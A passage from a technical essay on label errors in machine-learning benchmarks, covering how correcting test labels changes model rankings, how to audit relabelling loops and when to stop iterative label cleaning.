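Northcutt and his co-authors estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten common datasets. Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th on those images, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

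Part of that reversal is automatic, since a model that predicts the wrong label can't also match the corrected one. But it still means the larger networks had learned more of the labellers' systematic errors. If these images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Cleaning projects often start with data much noisier than that.

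Later corrections of other benchmarks have had effects of very different sizes:

- *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in an image, and two versions of the model InternVL2.5 fell to the bottom of the ranking.
- *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction, for systems that turn questions into database queries.
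- Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard had no correct label. Correcting them changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

It is therefore worth having people correct the test set. Of the ImageNet images whose labels all 66 of Guo's classifiers contradicted, 61% were mislabelled, so images where the model and label disagree are a good place to look for errors. But checking only those images removes the errors that lower the model's score and leaves the ones that raise it. Suppose 20 test labels are wrong and contradict the model, and another 20 are wrong in the same way as the model. Correcting only the first 20 raises the measured accuracy, while the model still gets credit for 20 wrong answers. The checkers also need a random sample of the images where the model and label agree.

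Models can be used to help label test data as long as people make the decisions. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators anonymous model suggestions, and they acknowledge that these may have influenced some decisions. They are more critical of benchmarks labelled by the models under test, because such benchmarks may measure how closely a model matches the training data of the model that labelled them.

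*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) shows how to tell real improvement from imitation of the relabelling model. The task is to decide which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Models relabelled a training set, changing 21% of its labels, and the researchers tested the retrained systems on two sets that no model in the study had helped to build. One system trained on the new labels scored higher even against the original human annotations of a test set, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to imitate the relabelling model.

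### Cleaner labels without a better model

Kozal and Woźniak also ran their method on wine quality data, with and without a filter that rejects new examples from classes that have become too common. Starting from 500 labelled examples, the two versions reached almost the same accuracy, although the shares of wrong labels in their training data differed by nearly 20 percentage points. Kozal and Woźniak suggest that networks tolerate a good deal of label noise, or that some wrong labels smooth the boundary between classes, but they did not test either explanation.

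*Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) points to a different cause. A relabelling loop removed almost half of the wrong labels from CIFAR images, but networks trained on the cleaned data were no more accurate. Accuracy did rise when the researchers gave the true label to every image the loop had correctly flagged. They concluded that the loop had corrected the easy images, which taught the network little, and had left the hard ones mislabelled.

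Label accuracy and model accuracy can move in opposite directions, as they did for OrganAMNIST, so the two audits cannot replace testing the classifier on checked data.

### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues also stop earlier if the labels have converged. Checking for convergence takes little compute, but some loops never converge. The 2019 CIFAR loop selected a fixed 10% of the images in every round, so its flags became less accurate as fewer errors remained.

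Another rule keeps the round with the best accuracy on a validation set. *SENT* (2021) uses it in a loop that filters and relabels sentences by the relationship they describe. *Robust Learning Under Label Noise With Iterative Noise-Filtering* (2019) also relies on validation accuracy, and filters the original labels afresh each round. Recognising the best round requires running at least one more after it. The best of many rounds will also look slightly better than it is, so the final accuracy has to be measured on a separate test set.

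| Rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Nothing | The number is a guess |
| No more label changes | Nothing | Shared errors also stop changing |
| Best validation accuracy | Checked validation labels | Small differences may be chance |
| Wu and colleagues' corrected error | The original noisy labels | Derived for linear models |
| Net gain in the audit | About 200 checks per round | Does not measure the model |

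For most projects, the audit and the validation set work best together, with a limit of perhaps three to five rounds. In each round, the practitioner audits the proposed flips and stops if the interval includes zero. Otherwise, the practitioner applies the flips, retrains, and keeps the new labels unless validation accuracy has clearly fallen. Saving the labels from every round makes it possible to return to an earlier set.

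Whatever rule is used to stop cleaning, two comparisons are essential. The first is with a model trained on the uncleaned labels, with the same settings and equal care in choosing when to stop training. Without that care the baseline is too weak, as in the closed-loop experiment with 1,000 trusted images. The second is with a single round of relabelling, because the first round made nearly all the changes in Thapaliya and colleagues' loops and produced most of the gain in several of the retraining experiments.

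The audit formula also works for these comparisons. Suppose that, on 1,000 checked test images, the round-three model avoids 35 of the single-round model's errors but makes 25 new ones. The gain is 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 points. Unless a larger test set or repeated training runs narrow that interval, the practitioner should keep the labels from round one.
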